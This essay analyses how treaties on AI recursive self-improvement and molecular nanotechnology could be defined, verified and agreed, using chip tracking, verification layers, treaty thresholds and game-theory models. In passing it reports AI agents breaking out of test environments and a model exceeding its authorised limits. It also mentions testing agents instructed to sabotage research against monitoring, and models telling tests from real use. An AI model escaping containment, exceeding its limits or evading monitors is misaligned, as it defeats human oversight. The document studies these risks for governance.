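Inspectors need a definition of what is forbidden before they can recognise a breach. Nuclear inspectors can measure material in kilograms, but recursive self-improvement still has no equivalent measure, although the work is hard to hide because it currently takes thousands of specialised chips. In molecular nanotechnology, a machine that makes all its own parts would be fairly easy to define, but inspectors would have little to look for in the years before anyone completed one.

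### Where routine development ends

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, defines recursive self-improvement in two parts. An AI system must be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and it must then use the improved version to make further improvements. For the second part, inspectors could ask for records of which model did which work on its successor. The first part is harder to apply because the definition sets no threshold for "meaningfully" and because people may have chosen, corrected or tested the changes.

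The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to emerge through many compounding improvements, and finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's research on AI security, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A system's configuration may be a better basis for a rule than its capability. A model with permission to change the code that trains its successor is more worrying than the same model answering a researcher's questions, and an auditor can check permissions.

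According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others apply it only to AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. A ban using the broad definition would have the same fault as a ban using Ord's, and a ban using the narrow definition would not cover any system disclosed so far.

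Regulators could use a scale instead of a single threshold. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint from September 2026 in which scientists in China sort AI systems into five levels of self-improvement. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually they improve how they improve themselves. Regulators could set different duties for different levels, but they would still have to decide which level a system had reached.

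A treaty on recursive self-improvement would need to define "self", a question Salvaggio raises. An experiment from earlier in 2026 shows why that could be awkward. An AI system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It tested training techniques, used the results to change its approach, and modestly raised the model's scores, but it was separate from the model it was training. If "self" meant a single model, a company could avoid the rule by having one model improve another, but if it included all the company's models and tools, the rule would cover most of modern AI research.

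### Indicators inside a company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track automated research. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work to review while leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed logs and can help check one another.

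Some of the metrics come from experiments. A company might compare the performance of AI systems alone, people alone, and mixed teams. It might also instruct an AI agent to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its normal working environment, then count how often the company's monitoring catches the agent. Other metrics come from daily operations, such as the share of AI-written work found defective at each level of review, or a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval. The company would get the number of researchers, the division of compute between activities, and compute's share of research spending from its accounts.

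A company's accounts are probably the most useful evidence for a suspicious outsider. A company can choose tests that make it look good, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Payrolls and chip purchases are harder to fake because employees, suppliers and tax authorities also have records of them. But they measure automation only indirectly, because compute's share of spending also rises when a company trains a larger model or pays more for its chips.

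Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also had more defects, that would be more alarming than either change alone. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide a single company far ahead of the others, which is what a regulator would most want to find.

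None of these metrics yet has a threshold that requires anyone to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that defect counts are lagging indicators, which reveal a loss of oversight only after mistakes have got through. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some figures on automation, including how often people have to intervene, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

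Some disclosures come from laws written for other purposes. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic, in an amended filing for its share offering, said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. A company that misleads investors risks lawsuits and penalties, so a warning in such a filing deserves more weight than one in a blog post. These filings don't cover governments or companies that do not sell shares to the public. Even a cooperative company can keep the best evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

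### What outsiders can see

Large-scale AI work is easier to observe than its results. A few firms make the most advanced chips, so governments can track sales and shipments. Thousands of chips need a building, cooling equipment and a large electricity supply, which satellite images and grid records may reveal. Ten thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, with their servers, draw more than 10 megawatts.

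The number of chips also limits the size of a training run. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums a chip performs. An H100 can do about 10^15 a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. If a developer achieves half that speed, 10,000 chips running for 90 days can perform

10,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can estimate the largest model it could have trained, but can't tell from that estimate whether the operator used the chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

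Employees can explain what a project was for, which can't be learned from a power meter. Researchers may also reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably building a bomb. Leading AI companies already publish little about their best methods, so a similar silence today would stand out less.

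### Six layers of verification

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no undeclared computing, either inside known data centres or at hidden sites. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks with fissile material.

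The paper describes six largely independent ways to check on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It draws on 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they compute | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
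| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work and check that the total matches the power used | Technical problems remain unsolved, and inspectors need their own secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
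| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may not trust the findings |

In the third layer, the operator declares each job and stores enough data for inspectors to repeat parts of it on a computer both sides trust. If the repeated parts give the same results, the inspectors accept that the job took place. They then add up the operations in all the declared jobs and compare the total with what the site's power use implies. Any difference may come from a secret job.

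The records would have to match very closely. In the example above, a 3 per cent discrepancy would be more than 10^24 operations, enough for a training run that the treaty described below would prohibit. Power use varies with the software and the temperature, so an honest operator might easily show a discrepancy of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest that features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but these features also pose some of the hardest security problems. A country might have tampered with the chips, so inspectors would need a way to compare the physical circuits with the published design.

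Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it is more likely to expose a violation that many people know about. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the violation in a given year, independently of the others. If 2,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 86 per cent. If 100 people know, it is less than 10 per cent. Automated research would reduce the number of people who need to know, so this layer would weaken as RSI advanced. But the work would then need more chips to run the AI researchers, which would make the technical layers more important.

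The paper warns that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, especially if the device that checks a chip can also switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would guard against abuse but could lengthen a response time that may already be too long.

### How long the tools would take to build

The staff-based layers could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified with the technical layers, but they expect that cheats could circumvent those layers until much more research is done. Many of the devices either do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker.

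Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025, deliberately made the problem harder. They assumed that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
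- treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

They still concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They would analyse the evidence in a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, without seeing each other's secrets. A joint system to detect emergencies in computing might become verifiable in the same period. Rules for AI in weapons would remain difficult to verify, because weapons move and their owners won't want rivals to examine them.

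The two papers' optimistic conclusions are encouraging, although the papers aren't fully independent, since Miles Brundage worked on both. Both assess designs that nobody has tried against a government that wanted to cheat. The schedule is a more immediate concern, because five years of work starting in late 2026 would finish in late 2031. If Todd's extrapolation to near-full automation by the end of 2027 is even roughly right, the first agreements would have to rely mainly on informants, interviews and intelligence.

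### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty

The most detailed proposal for using such methods comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sets three numerical limits:

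- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone from training it again. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

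Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, power data, tips and surprise inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored sites and would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Better controls built into the chips might later reduce the need for visits.

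The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could follow much of it through interviews, informants and intelligence. Developers of permitted medium-sized models might have to choose from a list of approved methods. An inspector who found a new algorithm in one of these training runs would have evidence of forbidden research.

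The coalition would begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries that broke the rules or did not join. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt the work. A government that refused an inspection would at least draw attention to itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

Scher and colleagues admit that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and the technology industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and centralises computing. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider these necessary. They acknowledge that leaving chips in existence shortens the breakout time. If the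 coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The political will for any of these measures did not exist when they wrote.

### Small clusters and better algorithms

The treaty's cluster limit leaves a gap even without scientific progress. Sixteen H100s running at half speed can perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks, so a small unmonitored cluster could exceed the limit for unapproved training before anyone had reason to inspect it. The same cluster would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

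A hundred such clusters, each within the size limit, could reach 10^24 in two weeks if Harack and colleagues' assumption about scattered training holds. Together they would contain 1,600 chips worth about $50 million, a small sum for a state. A violator would have to acquire the chips without the coalition noticing the pattern, link them and hide the traffic between them. That is much harder than running one cluster, but inspectors would still need to track small purchases as well as large buildings.

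Better algorithms would widen the gap. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If a task takes C operations now, after n years it will take

C / 3^n.

The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations when the treaty begins. The last column shows the cluster limit needed to give the same protection as the limit of 16 H100s did at the start.

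| Years of progress | Operations needed for the same model | Equivalent cluster limit (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

After about two and a half years, the equivalent limit would be a single chip. After 4.2 years, a model that originally took 10^26 operations to train would take only 10^24. Anyone could then train it without approval, and the hundred clusters could do so in a fortnight. The coalition could lower its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong.

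Training efficiency may also improve faster than threefold a year. If it doubles every 4.5 months, as the paper on intelligence explosions assumes, the 4.2 years fall to 2.5. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as the rate in the table, the 4.2 years would fall to five months.

The treaty therefore depends on its research ban, the part inspectors would find hardest to verify. Important ideas can come from small experiments. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, reports training its larger model on eight chips in three and a half days. The training used about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, less than a four-hundredth of the treaty's lower threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might have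 no warning of a comparable discovery in a small laboratory.

The ban could still be useful if some people broke it. To turn a secret discovery into a dangerous system, someone would have to train that system, which for some years would take many chips. If the ban cut progress to a quarter of its former pace, the 4.2 years would become almost 17. A few violators working in secret, without open journals or large experiments, might well be that slow. But the estimate is of little use for predicting a sudden breakthrough, or an approach to AI that never needed much compute.

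Models that already exist pose a harder problem. The treaty would let people keep using them, and inspectors would check whether chips were running a model or training one. But that check would not distinguish a model answering customers' questions from the same model searching for better algorithms, because in both cases the model is running. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, which a company or an army wants to keep secret.

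Scher and colleagues wrote that once developers had trained a system able to automate much of AI research, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as further training. Their draft concentrates on training because they hoped countries would act before such a system existed. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research under human supervision, so a treaty signed now might need to limit research by existing models, for example by restricting their access to training code or requiring logs of large internal projects.

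### What inspectors could look for in nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology has no input as easy to count as advanced chips. Thousands of laboratories use scanning probe microscopes to study surfaces, batteries and semiconductors. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order for medical research, and protein designers work in universities and drug companies. An inspector who listed all these tools and their users still wouldn't know whether anyone was building an assembler.

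The best evidence of a breach would be a pattern in the research results. A programme to build an assembler would need a growing set of reactions controlled by positioning molecules, then tools that could carry them out in sequence, and eventually tools that could make more tools. Laboratory notebooks and computer files would show such a plan more clearly than the equipment would. Inspectors would need to read these records and question the scientists, at sites with no obvious connection to weapons.

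Regulators could at least test for a self-replicating machine once it was built. The first test is whether it can make a working copy of itself from simple chemicals, which no current instrument comes close to doing. The second is whether it can also find its materials and energy outdoors, which would make it the free-living replicator that the Foresight guideline forbids. Regulators could write either test into a treaty more easily than a definition of recursive self-improvement. But a violator's machine would meet the first test only after most of the hard work was done, when hours or days might be left to respond. A useful ban would have to cover earlier steps, where often only intention separates an assembler programme from ordinary chemistry.

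Large-scale production might be easier to detect if it used as much power as Freitas's figures imply, but inspectors would not know in advance whether a factory was efficient enough to use less.

### Howard's and Altmann's proposals

In 2002 the disarmament scholar Sean Howard proposed an "inner space" treaty in the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*. His model was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibited weapons of mass destruction in orbit before any country had stationed them there. Howard wanted countries to agree to similar restraint at the scale of atoms and molecules while nanotechnological weapons were still hypothetical. An early agreement is attractive because no army has to give up a weapon it already depends on.

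The Outer Space Treaty is a poor guide to inspection, however. It lets countries visit one another's stations on the Moon, but gives them no right to examine a satellite before launch. Countries can at least track satellites from the ground, but nobody can watch molecular research from a distance. An inner space treaty would therefore need short-notice visits to undeclared laboratories, and inspectors would need to examine samples under their own microscopes.

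The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent. Any member can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the host may protect unrelated secrets while showing that it has complied. But in the convention's first 25 years, no member made such a request. Governments may hesitate to accuse a rival without strong evidence, and they would probably have less evidence of a breach involving molecular nanotechnology than of one at a chemical plant.

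In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the German physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann proposed limits on particular military uses of nanotechnology rather than a ban on the whole field. These uses included very small mobile robots, tiny self-contained sensors and implants in soldiers' bodies that served no medical purpose. He used the term "preventive arms control" to mean assessing a military technology before armies deploy it and limiting it if it would undermine existing treaties, make war more likely or harm people and the environment.

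Altmann's size limits would be easier to verify than Howard's broad prohibition because an inspector can measure a robot. Inspectors could look for finished devices at military bases, test ranges and factories without having to judge the purpose of basic research. They would still need wide access, since a banned sensor might fit in a pocket. They would also detect a weapon only after somebody had built it. That may be soon enough for small robots made in ordinary factories, but not for an arsenal that a molecular factory could produce in days.

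### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a large recursive self-improvement project than an early molecular nanotechnology programme, as long as advanced AI continues to need many chips. Nuclear inspectors have both a clear line between permitted and banned work and a scarce material to track, but inspectors of either of these technologies would lack at least one of the two.

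| | Nuclear weapons | RSI | MNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would check | Weight of fissile material | No agreed line; the size of training runs is a substitute | Whether a machine can copy itself, or survive outdoors |
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, for now | Specialist skill |
| Signs visible from outside | Large plants, stray particles | Chip sales, data centres, power use | Few before the first factory; perhaps power use afterwards |
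| Access needed | Nuclear sites, and sometimes undeclared ones | Data centres, company records, staff, and what models are working on | Ordinary laboratories, notebooks, samples and staff |
| Breach most likely to escape notice | A small centrifuge plant | Research on a few chips, or by models already in use | Early work that resembles ordinary chemistry |
| What weakens inspection over time | Smaller, more efficient centrifuges | Better algorithms, and fewer people in the research | Better instruments and AI-assisted design |
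| State of the methods | In use for decades | Staff-based methods nearly ready; technical ones need years of work | Proposals only |

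## Whether rivals would hold back

With better inspection, rivals could tell whether the others were keeping an agreement, but each would still have to decide whether to keep it. People who doubt that anyone would hold back from RSI often describe the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Whether the description fits depends on how much damage people expect from RSI, and on whether a second project makes the danger worse.

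### Conitzer's game

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) models the choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and each project does expected damage d (r in the paper) to each player. If d is 1/2, the expected damage to each player from one project is half the benefit of starting it.

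Suppose that damages add up, so that two projects do twice as much harm as one. The players then get these results:

| Outcome | In general | d = 1/4 | d = 3/4 | d = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2d each | 1/2 each | −1/2 each | −2 each |
| Only one starts: result for that player | 1 − d | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only one starts: result for the other | −d | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

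At d = 3/4, the game is a true Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival starts, a player loses 3/4 by holding back but only 1/2 by starting too. If the rival holds back, the player gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. Both players therefore start, and each loses 1/2, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

At d = 1/4, both players also start, but each gains 1/2, so neither would want a treaty. At d = 3/2, a player who starts loses more than they gain, even if the rival holds back. A player who understood this would hold back without a treaty.

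When damages add up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − d, whatever the rival does. The dilemma therefore exists only when d is between 1/2 and 1. In that range, an agreement needs an expected penalty for a breach that is larger than 1 − d. If d were 3/4 and inspectors caught half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed half the benefit of RSI.

But damages may not add up. Perhaps RSI would always end humanity or would never do so, and nobody knows which. A second project would then add no risk. With d = 3/2, the results are as follows, with player A's result first in each pair:

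| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A should hold back too. If B starts, A will suffer the damage anyway and might as well start too and get the benefit. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. Both players start in one, and neither starts in the other, which is much better. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both take part.

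Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. If one neighbour lights them, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, since the duplex will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Both might end up lighting candles, crazy as that seems, if they had always lit tiny ones safely and then only large ones were on sale. Conitzer suggests AI companies may be in a similar position, because everyone is used to pushing ahead with less ambitious systems.

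In the Stag Hunt, a player does better by holding back if the probability p that its rival will hold back is greater than 1/d. The more dangerous RSI is, the less the players need to trust each other. At d = 3/2, p must be above two-thirds, while at d = 10 it only has to be above 10 per cent.

Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between his two extremes. The middle row below extends his game to a case where a second project adds half as much damage as the first.

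| Extra damage from a second project | Both gain by building | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Holding back is always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much again | d below 1/2 | d from 1/2 to 1 | Never | d above 1 |
| Half as much | d below 2/3 | d from 2/3 to 1 | d from 1 to 2 | d above 2 |
| None | d below 1 | Never | d above 1 | Never |

Conitzer sets the effect of a rival's success on a player at zero, which leaves out the harm a player may suffer simply from falling behind. He says the choice doesn't matter for his argument, but it affects how often the dilemma arises, though not either player's best reply. If a rival's success harms a player as much as its own success would benefit it, and damages add up, any d between 0 and 1 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hostile armies are more likely to be in that position than companies that could share a growing market.

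### How the dispute over feasibility depends on d

Disagreements about whether a ban could work are often disagreements about d. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that superhuman AI would kill everyone implies a d far above 1. On that view, a ban only requires governments to act in their own interest, and the hard part is persuading them of the danger. Someone who puts d at 3/4 will expect cheating and want penalties, while someone who puts it at 1/4 will see no reason for a ban.

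Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The third is a claim about d. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would be rational if each company's damage adds to the total, but if it doesn't, a company that expected its rivals to continue would gain nothing by stopping. The promise would then become harder to keep as the danger increased.

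Rivals may also disagree about d. Suppose one government believes it is 1/4 and another believes it is 3/2. The first will start in either version of the game. The second will hold back if damages add up and join in if they don't. Inspection would not change the first government's mind, but evidence about the danger might, as it did for the scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria.

Better safety research would lower d, but in this model a partial improvement can make agreement harder. If damages add up and d falls from 3/2 to 3/4, two players who would both have held back will now both start, and each will be worse off. Safety work avoids this problem only if it gets d below 1/2 or comes with an enforceable agreement.

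Conitzer doubts that anyone can estimate d yet. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the participants imagined different outcomes:

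- AI might become much better at what it already does, such as hacking and proving theorems, while staying mostly in the digital world.
- It might run factories and robots on its own, but still reason in ways people could follow.
- It might come to think in ways people could not understand at all.

The expected damage could be far larger in the third case than in the first. Most people at the event would have put d well above 3/2, but most of them already worried about RSI.

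The game also treats starting RSI as a single decision, although companies hand research over to AI gradually. Conitzer points out that governments could create a clear decision by defining a red line. Rivals would then have something specific to refrain from, which is especially necessary in a Stag Hunt.

### Sabotage and deterrence

The players in Conitzer's model can only start or hold back, but real governments can also attack each other's projects. Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models a race between the United States and China. In the simplest version of the model, the two countries sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

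Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AI might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. This is surprising in the case of repeated play, which usually encourages cooperation because players can punish cheating in later rounds. Perhaps a decisive breakthrough could end the game before anyone had a chance to punish cheating. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or AI systems that don't behave as their makers intended. Like Conitzer, he finds that shared danger can make restraint rational.

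In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. To limit escalation, the paper recommended that states make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities.

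In Conitzer's terms, sabotage lowers the expected benefit of starting. When damages add up, sabotage will deter a player if the expected loss exceeds 1 − d. Root treats mutual sabotage as the bad result of failing to cooperate, while Hendrycks and his colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough.

The main criticism of MAIM is that states may not know when to carry out the threat. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that a state can hardly miss, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be ambiguous. If it waits for proof, it may act too late, and if it responds to a false alarm, it may start a war over ordinary research. The difficulty is greatest when existing models do the research, because outsiders can hardly distinguish this from ordinary use of the models. Sabotage might also delay a developer only briefly if it kept copies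 of its models elsewhere.

Abandoning the MAIM doctrine would not remove the danger of a preventive attack, however, because a government could see reason to attack without it. Zvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country about to face a superintelligent rival might consider preventive action, including war, because waiting could leave it helpless. Clear warnings and limits might still make an attack less likely, but they would work much better alongside inspection.

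### Arsenals that could double in hours

Military rivalry is also the main obstacle to restraint in molecular nanotechnology. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) argues that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate between the great powers, but that self-replicating factories would make any confrontation between rough equals unstable.

Gubrud argued that a country with such factories could quickly build a vastly larger arsenal at little cost. Holding back would mean deliberately keeping its forces far smaller than it could afford, and he doubted that rivals would do this for long. Each would want to start building no later than the others. If the number of factories doubled every hour, as in the example of the one-kilogram factory, a ten-hour head start would give a country about a thousand times as many factories as its rival, at least until it ran short of power.

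Gubrud expected that as the arsenals grew, the two sides' forces would come into close contact at sea and in space, and whichever struck first would have an advantage. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, might become vulnerable. Many of the new weapons would be secret or untested, and some would exist only as designs ready for production, so neither side could be sure it would be able to retaliate. He also expected countries to trade less once they could make most things at home, which would remove one of their reasons to keep the peace.

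An arms race with molecular factories is much closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than a race towards uncontrollable AI would be. A factory's owner would expect to control the weapons it made, so building them might do the owner little harm, while a rival's arsenal would be a direct threat. Gubrud regarded a self-replicating germ designed to kill particular populations as a poor weapon, because it would endanger its makers and do little against an enemy with automated forces. Governments could agree to ban such a germ without giving up much, as with gray goo, but a limit on ordinary weapons from molecular factories would need inspection and penalties.

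Gubrud thought it unlikely that one country would gain a decisive lead. Being first by a few years would cost a great deal, others would soon follow, and nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were highly refined. This makes a quick conquest less likely but a confrontation between equals more likely. He proposed arms control and verification, and believed the world would ultimately need an integrated security system.

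He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed perhaps five years' work away. In 1997 he wrote that no race existed because nobody was close, and that still appears to be true. Governments therefore have time to make the kind of early agreement Howard proposed, but little reason to hurry.

### What companies gave up in 2026

For RSI, the models can now be compared with how companies and governments have behaved. A statement is weaker evidence than an act that requires a sacrifice, but how much weaker depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at d = 3/4, a player who plans to start gains by persuading its rival to hold back, so its promises deserve little trust. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, a player who starts gets a payoff of −1/2 whatever the rival does, so it has no such reason to lie.

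| Date in 2026 | Act | Cost to those who acted | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops a pledge to pause | None | Removal of a restraint |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Training time | Costly restraint |
| 12 September | Leading companies endorse a slower pace | None at once | Statement |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work and shelves a release | Training time and possible sales | Costly restraint |
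| 28 September | Heads of state call for control of frontier AI | None at once | Statement |
| 29 September | Technology companies sign the White House accord | No enforceable duty | Statement |
| 16 November | The United States tightens chip controls | Some exports | Restriction on a rival |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI | None | Statement |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | At least six weeks | Costly restraint |

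Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company would make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but also in a Stag Hunt if it expected its rivals to continue.

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents led to pauses at the company and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, it said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the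 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, and it did not wait for its rivals to pause too. But a company whose agents break out of their test environments risks lawsuits, new regulation and damage to its own systems. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company will stop when it sees a danger to itself, but weaker evidence that it would hold back when most of the harm would fall on other people.

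The slogan of the September debate came from "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees to the US government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the weaker models of the time would have revealed little about the risks of stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but said limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry and then between countries.

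Such a plan makes most sense in a Stag Hunt, where companies will slow down if they can see others doing so. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. By the end of November, Anthropic had acted on at least one promise by starting to work with embedded evaluators.

There was less evidence of the slowdown. Almost seven weeks after Amodei's essay, METR was still collecting its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. METR was not testing whether Anthropic had kept its word, and a change of policy would take time to affect the results. But the essay did not describe what Anthropic was already doing.

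Anthropic's measures of 30 November went further. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if security was not good enough by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. But smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

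Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he described the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he needs to stop. Häggström supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. The legal minimum Amodei proposes would total 12 to 18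 months, but the actual delay might be shorter, since older models could keep doing research during each wait.

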